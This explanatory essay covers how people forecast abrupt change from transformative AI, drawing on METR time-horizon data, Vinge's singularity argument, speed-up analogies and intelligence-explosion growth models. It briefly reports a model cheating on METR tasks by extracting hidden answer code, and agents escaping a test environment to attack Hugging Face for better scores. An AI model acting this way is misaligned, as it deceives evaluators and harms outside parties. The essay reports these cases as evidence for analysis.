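# How people imagine and forecast sudden change from transformative AI

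## What counts as a sudden step change

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some forecasters expect this change to come abruptly, because once AI systems can do the research that improves AI, decades of progress could happen in a few years or even months. Companies, governments and research groups try to anticipate what would follow using mathematical models, written scenarios, surveys and role-play. This is difficult for all of them because the more the world changes, the less people's experience of the present helps them picture the result.

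Two related terms describe what AI can do rather than how it affects the world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. An AGI would not transform the economy if nobody deployed it, and AI could plausibly transform the economy while still failing at some tasks that clerks find easy.

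Small differences in wording can move forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but that seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap. People also disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date AGI to about that time, and perhaps to the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). The model had scored 99.9%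 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a specialised software layer, and 62.7% with the test's neutral software. The test's organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

### From Good's argument to the present

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the central argument in a 1965 essay on the "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as a machine that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People now use "intelligence explosion" for any sharp acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI systems doing the research.

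Good's argument implies that AI would keep improving, but his premises don't determine how long each redesign takes or whether each improvement takes more effort than the last. Researchers use growth equations to try to settle the second question. Later writers named the period from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it the "takeoff", and they call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge added the idea of a prediction horizon, past which humans cannot anticipate events because smarter minds shape them.

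In the present-day version of the argument, the speed-up starts earlier than in Good's, because AI can speed up AI research by taking over a good share of the work, even if it doesn't beat people at everything. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures the capabilities of AI systems, published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Human researchers still ran the process. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, a far larger speed-up than the measured one.

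The cause is less certain than the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

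"RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, a phrase now used in at least two senses. The Indian Express uses it only for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it for the whole process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. If METR is right about Anthropic, recursive self-improvement is already happening in OpenAI's sense but not in the newspaper's.

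### Discontinuities, steep trends and surprises

A step change is a change so large and fast that life or capability after it no longer resembles what came just before. People who predict one may mean a discontinuity, a steep trend, or a surprise. A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. Researchers usually measure it in years of progress at the old rate, so if a quantity has doubled every year and a new device multiplies it by eight overnight, the jump equals three years of progress. A steep trend has no jump, but conditions change before people adjust. A surprise depends on the observer, who was paying attention to something else or expected slower change.

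Sudden technical change and deep social change do not always occur together. The atomic bomb of August 1945 was a discontinuity, with the energy of some 15,000 tons of TNT when the largest conventional bombs of the war held less than ten. Yet ordinary life went on under deterrence and treaties, as Makrehchi (2025) observes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. The Industrial Revolution broke the limits on growth that had held in every earlier age, but it did so in waves across two centuries. Makrehchi concludes that history contains no true singularity, meaning a rupture that makes familiar laws and institutions useless, and he proposes tests for whether AI will be one. One test treats AI as a normal technology for as long as simple scaling trends keep predicting its performance. That would detect a discontinuity but miss a steep trend, since predictable change can still be too fast for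 legislatures to keep up with. His test of absorption handles this case better because it compares the pace of change with the years that labour markets, schools and the law need to adapt.

Even with numbers, observers can disagree about whether a jump took place. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that there was a single jump, at the model Mythos, with progress at the old rate before and after it. That account fails once the unreleased models are included, and the pattern is instead a faster rate of progress. A company that improves its models continuously but releases them only occasionally will appear to outsiders to advance in jumps.

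### How a smooth curve crosses a line

The best-known steep trend in AI is the rise in time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating task length to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon typically finishes an eight-hour task several times faster than a person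 would.

Suppose the horizon is one hour today and doubles every four months, so that after *m* months it is 2^(*m*/4) hours. It reaches eight hours after three doublings, or 12 months, and a 40-hour week after log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 doublings, or about 21 months. The growth rate is constant throughout. But for someone whose work comes in week-long projects, the system goes in under two years from helping with hour-long pieces of a project to finishing the whole project half the time.

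The same arithmetic looks more abrupt for a single 40-hour task. If each doubling of the horizon also doubles the odds of success, an assumption made only for illustration, the odds equal the horizon divided by the length of the task.

| Month | 50% time horizon | Chance of completing a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 2% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 17% |
| 21 | 40 hours | 50% |
| 29 | 160 hours | 80% |

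The system is nearly useless for the job for the first year, but seventeen months later it succeeds four times in five. At a slower pace, the same pattern takes longer to unfold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, reported that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. At seven months per doubling, the 40-hour mark is about three years away.

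Actual models have followed a similar path. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval on the last estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails to set an upper bound on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. In its January release, METR (2026) had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task suite.

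In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR's newest results, from a revised suite with much longer tasks, appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they agree with the earlier series. An increase from 3 hours to 40 in the thirteen months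 between GPT-5 and Astra means doubling about every three and a half months. If the figures hold, AI has just crossed the 40-hour line in the example.

### What the crossing means for real work

"A week's work" here means what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in a week, without a regular employee's background knowledge. METR's tasks are mostly software, are self-contained, and can be scored by a program, unlike the work in most jobs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two additions to the November suite that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

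Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are contrived and its human sample is small and biased. This criticism is fair for the measured time horizons but too strong for their growth trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. If horizons double every four months, an error that large would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by about five months.

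Naam calculates that AI agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the benchmark implies tasks 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. By the same rule, a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 20 months, if agents improve at real work as fast as they do on the benchmark. Naam says they don't, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Yet OpenAI reports that unaided success on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. Both could be true if agents are improving quickly on long tasks but still failing a persistent share of short ones. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which will matter more.

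The curve is also smooth partly because of the choice of unit. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model that improved at a constant rate, measured by the difficulty of the tasks it could do, would appear to improve suddenly between 2 and 30 minutes.

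Someone who tried ChatGPT at its launch and next looked at AI in February 2026 would have missed more than ten doublings, but even people who follow AI closely can be surprised. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. If Astra's horizon is a 40-hour work week, the outcome would reach her 80th percentile before the end of the year. She knew the curve well but misjudged how much weight to give its most recent stretch.

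### Four ways of looking ahead

The main tools for forecasting such a change are models, scenario forecasts, surveys and tabletop exercises. To build a model, forecasters write their assumptions as equations, such as how much research effort each improvement requires, and calculate how fast progress would then be. A scenario forecast is a dated, causally connected account of one possible future, written as a best guess and not as entertainment. The best-known is *AI 2027*, published in 2025. A survey collects dates or probabilities from many people. Some surveys include conditional forecasts, which estimate an outcome assuming another event has already happened. In a tabletop exercise, participants play governments, companies or AI systems and move through a possible future turn by turn.

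All four depend at some stage on a person's sense of what is plausible, and people have the least to base that sense on when they imagine a world after a step change. Whether this difficulty makes forecasts of the step less useful depends partly on what the forecasts are for. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the predictive signal in some inputs, such as trends in computing power, from forecasting's use in working out options before anyone knows which future will come. They compare the second use to defence planning, where officials prepare for a contingency without first agreeing on its probability. It is less clear how they could prepare without some picture of the contingency.

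## Whether the world after the change can be pictured at all

Vernor Vinge believed that no reliable picture of the world after the change is possible. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought this intelligence could come from AI, large computer networks, people closely linked to computers, or biology. He argued that in each case, events would soon move beyond what humans can foresee.

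### Vinge's argument

Vinge argued that animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which has to try out each change in the real world. Humans can try out ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He expected machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds to accelerate progress again, including progress in creating still smarter minds. He thought the result would differ from human history as much as humans differ from other animals. He called this event the Singularity and thought people would then have to discard their models of the world. The word has a similar meaning in astrophysics. *Is This the Singularity?* explains that a singularity there is a point where gravity is so strong that the usual equations stop making sense.

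Speed alone doesn't lead to that conclusion, since a process can be both fast and predictable. The argument also needs a premise about minds. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, calls it Vinge's Principle: anyone who could predict exactly what a smarter agent would do would have to be that smart themselves. The full argument is then:

1. Minds smarter than ours will make the decisions that shape events.
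2. To predict exactly what a mind will decide, one must be at least as smart as that mind.
3. Humans therefore cannot predict those decisions, and models of the future that rely on human decision-makers fail.

Vinge supported this mainly with analogies. He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running faster, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. A weakly superhuman mind is easier to picture because we know roughly what people do when they have more time. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

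Vinge also remarked that science-fiction writers had met the problem first, because they try to write specific stories about what technology will do. They had once set their galactic empires millions of years in the future. By 1993 even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to an age after humans, and writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge had the same difficulty early in his career, when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John W. Campbell rejected the story, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

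Vinge and others did write such stories. The Singularity features in most of Vinge's fiction, usually as an AI that becomes godlike almost at once after it crosses some threshold, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* includes Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, which follows three generations of a family until something begins converting the planets of the solar system into a giant computer. But fiction is weak evidence for or against our ability to forecast the world after the change. Superhuman minds are hard to write about because a novelist needs characters whom readers can follow, but forecasters might still be able to say something useful about them, and a novel can be convincing without being right.

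### Predicting the winner without the moves

Vinge's Principle is about exact decisions, but forecasters usually care about results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates the difference with a chess example in *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose a weak player watches Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, play an ordinary grandmaster. She can't tell from the moves which man is stronger, and her best guess at either man's next move is whatever looks good to her. She should still expect Kasparov to win. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can confidently predict that the car will end up at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

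*Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, to show that someone can be completely uncertain about each step and nearly certain about the result. Suppose an observer has no idea which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will choose, and so gives each a probability of 5%. The observer would be just as uncertain about a program that picks among the same moves at random, but would expect Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose. The observer should also suspect that a strange move by Deep Blue is better than it looks, whereas a strange move by the random program is probably a blunder.

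This refutes the idea that we can know nothing about smarter minds, but the chess example depends on the observer knowing that Kasparov wants to win, that he is good at winning, and that his opponent is weaker. If several superhuman systems with different goals competed on roughly equal terms, the situation would be more like a match between two Kasparovs, and the observer would have no reason to favour either. The prediction is also very coarse, since "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of final positions. People who ask what life will be like after superintelligence mostly want the details that such a prediction leaves out.

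Chess also has a fixed boundary. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. AI agents with access to computers and networks have no such limit. *Is This the Singularity?* recounts how hundreds of agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, to get better test scores. An observer could have predicted that the agents would try to score well, but would have missed the attack if they had considered only the moves available inside the test.

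### Three schools, and which of them forbids forecasting

People often mean different things by "the Singularity". Yudkowsky (2007) sorts these meanings into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. The last column below shows what each strong claim implies for forecasters.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Forecasting past the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, which allow us to date future inventions | Possible, and fairly precise |
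| Event horizon | Smarter-than-human minds will create a future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Impossible |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop | The loop rapidly produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Possible in outline, but trends from the human era no longer give the pace |

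Yudkowsky attributes the first school to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the second to Vinge, and the third to Good and himself. He argues that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might expect superhuman AI this century and also use Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, to describe the computers of 2099. They would be trying to predict what minds smarter than their own will do, which is impossible under the strong event-horizon claim. They would also be assuming that those minds will improve chips no faster than people did, which contradicts a rapid intelligence explosion.

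Only the strong event-horizon claim rules out forecasting altogether. The school's core claim is that the future will be strange, and a strange event can still be predictable, as an eclipse is to an astronomer. Much present-day use of the phrase fits the core claim. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture titled "Inside the Event Horizon" at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 477* that he wanted economists and policymakers to expect significant, rapid change, and that he concentrated on how humanity could share the benefits. Both aims require some ability to forecast, which the strong claim rules out.

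### What still constrains the future

The most thorough early examination of the strong claim was *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), for which the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprint eight of the comments under the same title. Several commentators thought they could say something about the world after superhuman intelligence, though they relied on different constraints.

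Michael Nielsen, a physicist, relied on physical and mathematical limits. Relativity very probably forbids signals that travel faster than light, and computer scientists have proved that some problems have no efficient solution even on a quantum computer. Researchers can also find new limits in old theories. In 1982 two groups used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Such limits are the most dependable constraints, but they leave most questions about society open. The speed of light limits how fast a civilisation could spread between stars, but a government can't use it to predict employment. Nielsen wasn't sure that forecasters could say much about social, political and economic institutions.

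The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that goals could narrow the possibilities further. If people build a superintelligence and give it their values, a forecaster needs to know only which values its likely creators hold. Each set of values would correspond to a different final state of the world, much as Kasparov's wish to win corresponds to a set of final chess positions. But this works only if the creators succeed, and Bostrom allowed that they might give the system values they didn't intend. Even if the system has the intended values, it may be very hard to work out what sort of world best satisfies them. Bostrom also observed that if the strong claim were true, there would be no reason to try to steer the change, because nobody could anticipate the consequences of present actions. That implication is unwelcome to planners, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

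Max More, another philosopher, put more weight on institutions. He argued that to change the world, a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of people and companies, most of which move slowly. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains began to appear. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His argument is a good reason to expect familiar laws, firms and habits to persist for a while after the first superhuman systems appear. It is a weaker guide to what happens later, because More was describing AI systems that must work at the pace of human organisations. If AI systems also staffed those organisations, much of the delay could disappear.

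Forecasters can also use the order of events. Vinge's prediction horizon begins only when smarter minds start to shape what happens, so ordinary forecasting can still address who builds those minds and under which laws. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, relies on this. It argues that some dangers will arrive before there is a superintelligence able to help with them, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. It also predicts that research based on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, would accelerate more than drug development or high-energy physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. Such forecasts are most reliable for the period before the horizon. But if Bostrom is right that the creators' values decide the outcome,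 a good forecast about the creators also gives some information about what happens after it.

Vinge and Hanson also disagreed about whether humans could understand superhuman minds at all. Vinge had compared the gap between those minds and ours to the gap between people and goldfish. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, while humans can reason abstractly about many kinds of mind. He thought the future after the change would be hard to foresee in the ordinary way, not impossible to foresee as Vinge believed. His reply is a good answer to the claim that we could never understand a superhuman strategy, even with an explanation, but forecasters have the harder task of anticipating the strategy before anyone explains it.

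In the mailing-list debate that followed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney argued that a butterfly's instinct to avoid large animals is a successful, if limited, model of people, because people sometimes try to catch butterflies. Humans might likewise get a few simple things right about superhuman minds. But the instinct doesn't help a butterfly when a farmer ploughs its meadow. It also developed over countless generations of trial and error, whereas humans would be meeting superintelligence for the first time.

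By then Vinge was defending a milder claim than the opaque wall. He wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", but admitted that he liked to speculate about them. He thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely possibility, and the second most likely was that no Singularity would happen because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Hanson complained that the concept now meant little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Still, the milder claim is more defensible. It allows forecasts of the world after the change, but gives a reason to trust them less the more they depend on what the new minds will decide.

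### Five centuries in five years

Some writers have instead tried to convey how fast the change might feel without predicting its details. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led *AI 2027*, did this in a LessWrong post on 25 February 2026, which Twyman reproduces in *The Approach of the 2030s*. Kokotajlo expects millions, then billions, then trillions of broadly superhuman AIs to think and act at 100 times human speed or faster. To show what living beside them might be like, he imagines a typical person in England who lives from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time 100 times more slowly than everyone else, so that the 500 years feel like five.

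In the first year the country changes its official religion several times, but the person still reads by candlelight and travels by horse in December, as in January. Late in the second year an engine starts pumping water out of mines, and the person doesn't see why anyone is excited. The third year is the last in which the world feels familiar to them. In the fourth, railways appear in January, the telegraph in March, the telephone in July and the aeroplane in November. In the fifth, people land on the moon in June, by November everyone carries a smartphone, which the person can't use until a child shows them how, and at the end of December a computer program can hold a conversation.

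The ratio stays at 100 to 1 throughout, yet daily life hardly changes for the first three of the five years. The upheaval comes late because historical change sped up with industrialisation. Someone who judged the whole period by its first three years would have been badly wrong, even though they lived beside people who moved 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo gives three reasons why the analogy may understate what is coming:

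- The human population in the story grows from about 400 million to about 7 billion, or roughly 17-fold. The number of AIs would grow by many factors of ten, from a small fraction of the human population to far more than all of it.
- The people in the story stay at 100 times the narrator's speed, but AIs would probably get faster.
- The people of 1900 were at most a little smarter than those of 1500, whereas AIs would become much smarter over time. Kokotajlo considers this more important than the difference in speed.

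The third reason is Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. The English neighbours are weakly superhuman at most, since they are ordinary people with more time.

All three reasons point towards faster or stranger change, but the analogy may also exaggerate the pace, because it speeds up everything except the narrator, including harvests, furnaces, ships and the upbringing of children. A railway that took ten years to build goes up in about five weeks of the narrator's time, but its builders still had ten years to smelt iron and dig tunnels. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person gets nearly two years' worth of thinking out of a week, but concrete poured at the start of that week has had only a week to set. For the analogy to hold in full, machines would have to speed up construction, experiments and social change as well as thought. Growth models can be used to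 estimate how much these physical and economic bottlenecks would slow AI down.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a smaller speed-up and deals with this problem more directly. It describes a world in which everything discovered or invented between 1925 and 2025 arrived within ten years of 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. If social change accelerates equally, the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A president who took office in 1925 would finish a four-year term with the technology of 1965.

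The paper then points out a flaw in this first version. If every process ran ten times as fast, people would think and negotiate faster too, and history would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from technology speeding up while human thought, learning and official timetables don't. So the paper offers a second version in which the century takes its usual length, but everyone is awake for one hour and forty minutes a day. New weapons and political movements appear when they did in history, but people have a tenth of the time to understand them.

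The worry about decisions has some historical support. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the missile negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have led to a different and far riskier course, though this is one participant's judgement about one crisis. The waking-hours version also leaves out any help people might get in their shortened days. According to the paper, superintelligent advisers could improve decisions significantly, but human brains and institutional schedules would probably remain the limit.

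These exercises convey pace well, and Kokotajlo's also conveys the confusion of someone who keeps falling behind. They convey uncertainty less well, because the reader already knows how the story turns out. Kokotajlo's narrator ends up with a clean house, plenty of food and a desk job, which readers recognise as their own world. This happy ending depends partly on the choice of country, since the same five centuries would have looked very different to a native inhabitant of the Americas. It also depends on the fast neighbours being human. They wanted workers, customers and voters, so they had reasons to bring the narrator along. Kokotajlo limits his analogy to a future in which all goes well, but AIs might have none of those reasons.

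When it turns from the past to the future, Forethought's paper asks readers to imagine every development they would normally expect by 2125 happening within ten years. Nobody can list those developments, just as nobody in 1925 could have listed the internet, genetic engineering and the contraceptive pill. Humans produced all the surprises of the last century, so this ignorance doesn't depend on superhuman minds. Some of what Vinge saw as a wall may therefore be the usual difficulty of predicting a hundred years ahead, now applied to the next ten. History can help people get used to that difficulty. But it has no examples of choices made by minds smarter than any human, and people make all the decisions in both of the paper's exercises.

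## What growth models say about how abrupt the change could be

Growth models use equations to describe Good's feedback loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI. In these models, progress speeds up only if AI's ability to do research grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

### An equation that reaches infinity

Modellers often express this balance in a single equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines in detail. In slightly different notation, it is

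d*A*/d*t* = *k*·*A*^(1+*e*)

Here *A* is AI capability, d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it rises, *k* sets the initial pace, and *e* measures the strength of the feedback. If *e* is zero, a system twice as capable makes progress twice as fast, so capability grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year. If *e* is positive, that percentage rises over time, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *e* is negative, the percentage falls.

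When *e* is positive, the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total. Starting from *A* = 1, the solution is *A* = (1 − *e*·*k*·*t*)^(−1/*e*), which becomes infinite at time 1/(*e*·*k*). With *k* = 0.5 a year, the results are:

| Feedback strength *e* | *A* after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 3.5 years | Becomes infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 | never |
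| 0.25 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 10 | 8 years |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 4 years |

After one year the three curves are within 8% of one another, and nobody can measure AI capability that precisely. Two and a half years later, the highest is eleven times the lowest. An observer who measured *e* as 0.25 when it was 0.5 would expect the curve to reach infinity four years later than it actually would.

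Such errors are easy to make because *e* is the difference between two uncertain numbers. In the version of the model that Ord takes from growth economics, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, and *e* = λ − β. The number λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6. Then *e* is 0.2, and with *k* still at 0.5 the formula becomes infinite after ten years. If β is really 0.5, it becomes infinite in under seven years. If β is 0.9, *e* is negative and progress gradually fades.

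Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite. The formula has to stop matching reality before capability reaches infinity, so 1/(*e*·*k*) is a deadline by which something missing from the equation must have started to control growth, not a forecast of when any particular event will happen.

### How long each cycle takes

The equation ignores delay. It assumes that every improvement speeds up research at once, but a developer has to build a better system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. He proves that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If there is a minimum generation time, only a limited number of cycles fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount of capability.

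Suppose that capability (*A*) rises only once every three months, when a new model is ready, and that each rise equals what the old model could achieve in those three months. With *k* and *e* both at 0.5, *A* is about 40 after four years, when the smooth formula has already reached infinity, and about 1,300 after five. Growth still becomes explosive in the ordinary sense, but later, and *A* never becomes infinite.

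Ord thinks a plausible explosion would have several phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the work, each cycle of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then eventually levels off as the systems approach some limit. On this view the acceleration is temporary, but a lasting tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into every year.

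### What could hold the loop back

In September 2026, a group that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark assessed the evidence on these limits. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software, because a company can start using a better AI system almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years.

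The longest-standing obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. Steady progress in fields as different as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required more and more researchers, and AI could supply them. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

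Those researchers would still need computing power for experiments, and Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on how much this would limit them. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and they may learn to do it better. Training some of the largest models also takes three months or more. Developers can avoid part of this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much improvement is possible that way. Data may also run short, especially in fields such as biology, where an AI system can't check its answers as quickly as in mathematics or programming.

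The most general objection is that some tasks are hard to automate. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), standard growth models usually predict explosive growth if AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks, but growth can also stay limited in these models when automation is nearly complete, because the remaining tasks become bottlenecks. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these tasks "weak links". *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their model, in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. Growth is still slower than one might expect, because extra output from one task is a poor substitute for output from another, and the human labour that some tasks need improves slowly.

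Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks instantly and for free. The human researchers all move to the remaining 10%, which then have ten times as many people as before. If every task is essential, research speeds up only tenfold, however good the AI becomes at its own tasks.

The height of this ceiling depends heavily on how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. The number σ measures this. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that with a share α of tasks automated, research can speed up by at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)). With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is tenfold if σ is zero, as in the example above, and about 370-fold at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61. Estimates of σ for research range so widely that both figures are possible. The weak-links argument is therefore a good reason to expect a limit, but we can't tell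 from it whether the limit would come before a drastic change or long after one.

The ceiling also rises as AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks. Both *Bridging Distant Ideas* and Chan and colleagues cite models in which an explosion is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The dispute is partly about how soon AI will master the remaining tasks, since a twenty-year wait for one of them would hold back the whole process, while a six-month wait would only delay it.

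### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Chan and colleagues use the returns to research effort, *r*, to judge whether progress would accelerate after full automation. Roughly, *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. Values above 1 correspond to a positive *e*. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

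Both conditions are hard to meet. The estimates of *r* come from limited data on research done by humans, and they don't show whether easy improvements would run out if discovery became much faster. The calculation also assumes that AI already does all the research. Chan and colleagues believe that today's productivity gains are still too small to trigger an explosion, but are probably approaching the level needed.

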